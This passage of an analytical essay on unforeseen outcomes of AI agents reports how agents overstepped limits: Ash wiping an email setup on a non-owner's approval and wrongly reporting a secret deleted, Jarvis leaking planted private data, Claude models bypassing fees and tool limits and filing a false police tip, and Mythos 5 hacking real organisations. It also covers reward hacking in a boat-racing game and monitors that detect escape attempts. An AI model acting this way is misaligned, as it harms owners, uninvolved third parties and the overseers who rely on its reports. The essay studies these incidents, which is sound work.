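In the first case, a researcher called Natalie, who was not the owner of the agent Ash, gave Ash a made-up password to keep secret. She later asked Ash to delete the email containing the password, but Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it offered to reset the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. She approved, then confirmed when Ash asked. The reset wiped the email setup on Ash's computer. That setup had taken people a long time to install, and the owner had to reinstall it by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on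 the mail provider's website.

Shapira and colleagues compare this to the frame problem, the classic AI problem of working out what an action changes and what it leaves alone. In their view, Ash didn't realize that its owner would lose the use of the email too. If so, Ash had a gap in its world model, like the governor who didn't foresee that people would breed snakes. The designers could easily have listed this outcome, since a program with full control of a computer might obviously delete something its owner needs. But they had set out to test whether Ash would reveal the secret to its owner, and destroying the email setup didn't answer that question.

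It is unclear from the conversation what Ash was unaware of. Ash called the reset "nuclear" and asked for confirmation, which suggests it understood that the action was drastic. Under Steele and Stefánsson's broad definition, it would still count as unaware if it needed further reflection to take the owner's loss into account. An experimenter could replay the conversation and ask Ash, just before the reset, who else uses the mailbox. If the question alone made Ash stop, it had probably overlooked the owner. If Ash named the owner and ran the reset anyway, the problem would be its judgement.

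Ash later described the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in a post that included the line "Nuclear options work". The researchers then heard from acquaintances that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for credential theft. Few designers would have foreseen that listing, but many could have foreseen that an agent's public posts might cause trouble for its owner. That prediction is specific enough to justify reading posts before they go out.

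The researchers planted a Social Security number, bank details and medical information in an owner's emails to see whether an agent called Jarvis would leak them. Jarvis refused a direct request for the number, then forwarded the full email with all of this information in it. In another test, an agent called Ash gave someone who wasn't its owner a list of 124 emails and the full text of nine. These leaks don't count as unlisted outcomes, because the researchers were testing for them. Jarvis's refusal also suggests that it could represent the leak but did not connect it with forwarding an email.

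### The false tip and other workarounds

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a token or fee requirement on some data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

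Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. But a fee, a token or a limit on a tool shows that someone had already foreseen the outcome it was meant to prevent. The designers may have failed to foresee only the route to that outcome. For example, they might never have thought of link shorteners, even though they knew they didn't want the tool to exceed its limits. An agent that stopped at every restriction would also be safe against routes that nobody had considered.

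The best-known case took place on 18 July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

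The people who set the exercise had told Claude to perform tasks on real pages, so they could have foreseen that it would submit a real form. They may not have imagined a false murder tip, but a rule against submitting forms would have prevented one. The police, who had no part in the exercise, were the most clearly unaware.

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, which was 81 days after the event. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police complained they had heard nothing for months. The tip was in their records all that time, but they had no reason to look for it. The delay in detecting and reporting it is a serious weakness in relying on deployment to reveal unknown outcomes, since designers can't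 add an outcome to their list until somebody has noticed it.

### Judgement, instructions and accepted risks

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents that provide the most plausible example of unawareness. An outside partner had built tests of hacking ability and told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error left the tests connected to the internet, and Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. The partner's instructions did not mention the possibility of real victims, so the models' unawareness would seem to explain what happened.

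Anthropic then edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm. Unawareness therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for this transcript, and poor judgement is a better one.

Weak instructions are a good explanation of the Philadelphia tip. An instruction to perform tasks on random web pages encourages a model to submit forms unless another instruction forbids it. In other cases people accepted a known risk. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests in which the British government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. The model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. Anyone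 who connects a hacking test to the internet can foresee that it might affect outsiders.

In 9 of the institute's 43 runs (21 percent), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 11 to 35 percent. This rate applies only to that test, which was run with internet access on and safeguards off. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate a rate. They wanted to prove that serious vulnerabilities exist, which requires only one example, and their participants were trying to cause failures.

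Even a huge search may not produce a useful rate. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four break-ins. It later found the fourth in a set of transcripts with internet access that the first scan had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Four in 481 million is not the risk of a break-in, because in many of those transcripts Claude had no opportunity to break into anything. The first stage of the wider search looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on only the 9.2 million transcripts that had them. A search like this misses harms that leave no sign the searchers have thought of, so case reports probably miss unlisted outcomes more often than familiar ones.

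A single report also can't establish a cause, because it doesn't show what the model would have done with different instructions or more information. Replaying a transcript with one change, as Anthropic did, is much more informative. Case reports can still extend the list. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a human. It also reacts when a model unexpectedly obtains internet access.

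### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would state the worker's reward for every action in every state of the world, which is almost never possible. Economists and lawyers have long studied the incomplete contracts that people write instead. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 has gaps. The parties don't intend to require delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten. Similarly, OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and the program went in circles hitting targets that earned points instead of finishing the race.

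Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such gaps in rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Only some of the reasons they give involve unawareness:

| Why contracts have gaps | Parallel in reward design | Is anyone unaware? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the circumstance | Harmful side effects | Yes |
| Thinking and drafting cost too much | Engineering costs too much | Perhaps, because the designer chose to stop looking |
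| A court could not verify the event | No known method can learn the reward | No |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward | Partly, because they expect news they can't yet describe |
| One party hides what it knows | A robot hides information to preserve its reward | Yes, the other party |

The second row fits *Agents of Chaos* well. An owner who gives an agent unrestricted control of a computer doesn't have to decide which commands it may use, but the agent then does some harm that a few hours of planning might have prevented.

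Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and culture fill the gaps. A court can read an unwritten term into a contract for the sale of peas, and people expect this and behave accordingly. Someone hired to clean a floor knows not to poison the cat, even if nobody mentioned it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that AI researchers try to reproduce the thinking people use to connect a short agreement with this background of law and culture.

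The comparison with courts is helpful, but a court fills the gap after the hurricane, when everyone knows about it, while an agent has to fill it before acting. An agent can also accept a norm but lack the facts needed to follow it. A cleaner who accepts that he mustn't harm the cat may still poison it if he has never heard of solvent fumes. A norm can also fail when an agent only partly understands it. Ash checked before doing something drastic, as a careful assistant should, but it checked with Natalie, who had no right to approve the loss of somebody else's email.

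### Principles for cases that nobody listed

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its GPT models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) compares this document to a constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs something like case law to interpret it. The article also explains that a short instruction such as "be helpful and safe" would not be enough, because people disagree about what it means and, without anything more precise to debate, would be leaving the decisions to the model.

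The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec gives general principles a larger role. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The Spec is now organized around five values: GPT should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open about its work, help people make their own decisions, and act with care. OpenAI removed much of the detailed guidance on style but kept its firm boundaries and its rules about whose instructions take priority.

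The new text is strongest where the model has information that the user has missed. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an instruction for GPT to consider how a user might respond to "overlooked consequences". GPT can raise these with the user, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's decision as a decision already made. The robot in the off-switch game could only announce its action, whereas under the Spec a robot with information about the fumes could explain the danger and let the owner choose.

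Another passage requires GPT to treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task appears to be a simulation. That principle would cover a test connected to the internet by mistake, without anyone having to list that mistake in advance. The behaviour of Mythos 5, though it is another company's model, gives some reason to doubt that a model would follow the principle.

OpenAI also lets users override the principle on controlling side effects. Mowshowitz regrets this, though it may change little in practice. The override could also remove protection against unlisted outcomes. For example, a household that told its robot not to worry about side effects might give up protection against fumes it had never heard of.

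Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that harm minimization includes accounting for the "foreseeable consequences" of a model's actions. This covers a cat poisoned by solvent fumes during cleaning, even if nobody writing the Spec thought of cats. But to act on the principle, the model has to know that solvent fumes poison cats, notice the cat, connect the two before it starts cleaning, and give the danger enough weight. The principle therefore depends on the model's understanding, so it helps when the model knows more about solvents than its designer does, but not when neither knows of the danger.

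It also makes the gap harder to find. A reader could see that the cleaning robot's original table had no entry for the cat, but can't tell from the words "minimize harm" which harms a model will overlook. Learned reward models are hard to inspect for the same reason. Examples can narrow the possible interpretations, but Mowshowitz finds many of the Spec's new examples too easy to show what GPT should do in difficult cases. OpenAI also evaluates its models on scenarios meant to cover as much of the Spec as possible, but these can reveal a misunderstood principle only in the situations they include.

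KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. One reason OpenAI gave in March is that some situations arise only when very many people use a model, so no training process can cover them all. OpenAI therefore revises the Spec in response to public feedback and problems found in testing, much as the parties to a contract renegotiate when circumstances change. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) gives developers independent guidance on writing such documents but lists eight open problems. Renegotiation works best when the parties soon learn that something has gone wrong. The Philadelphia police were not a party, and they could not have reported a tip they didn't know they had received.
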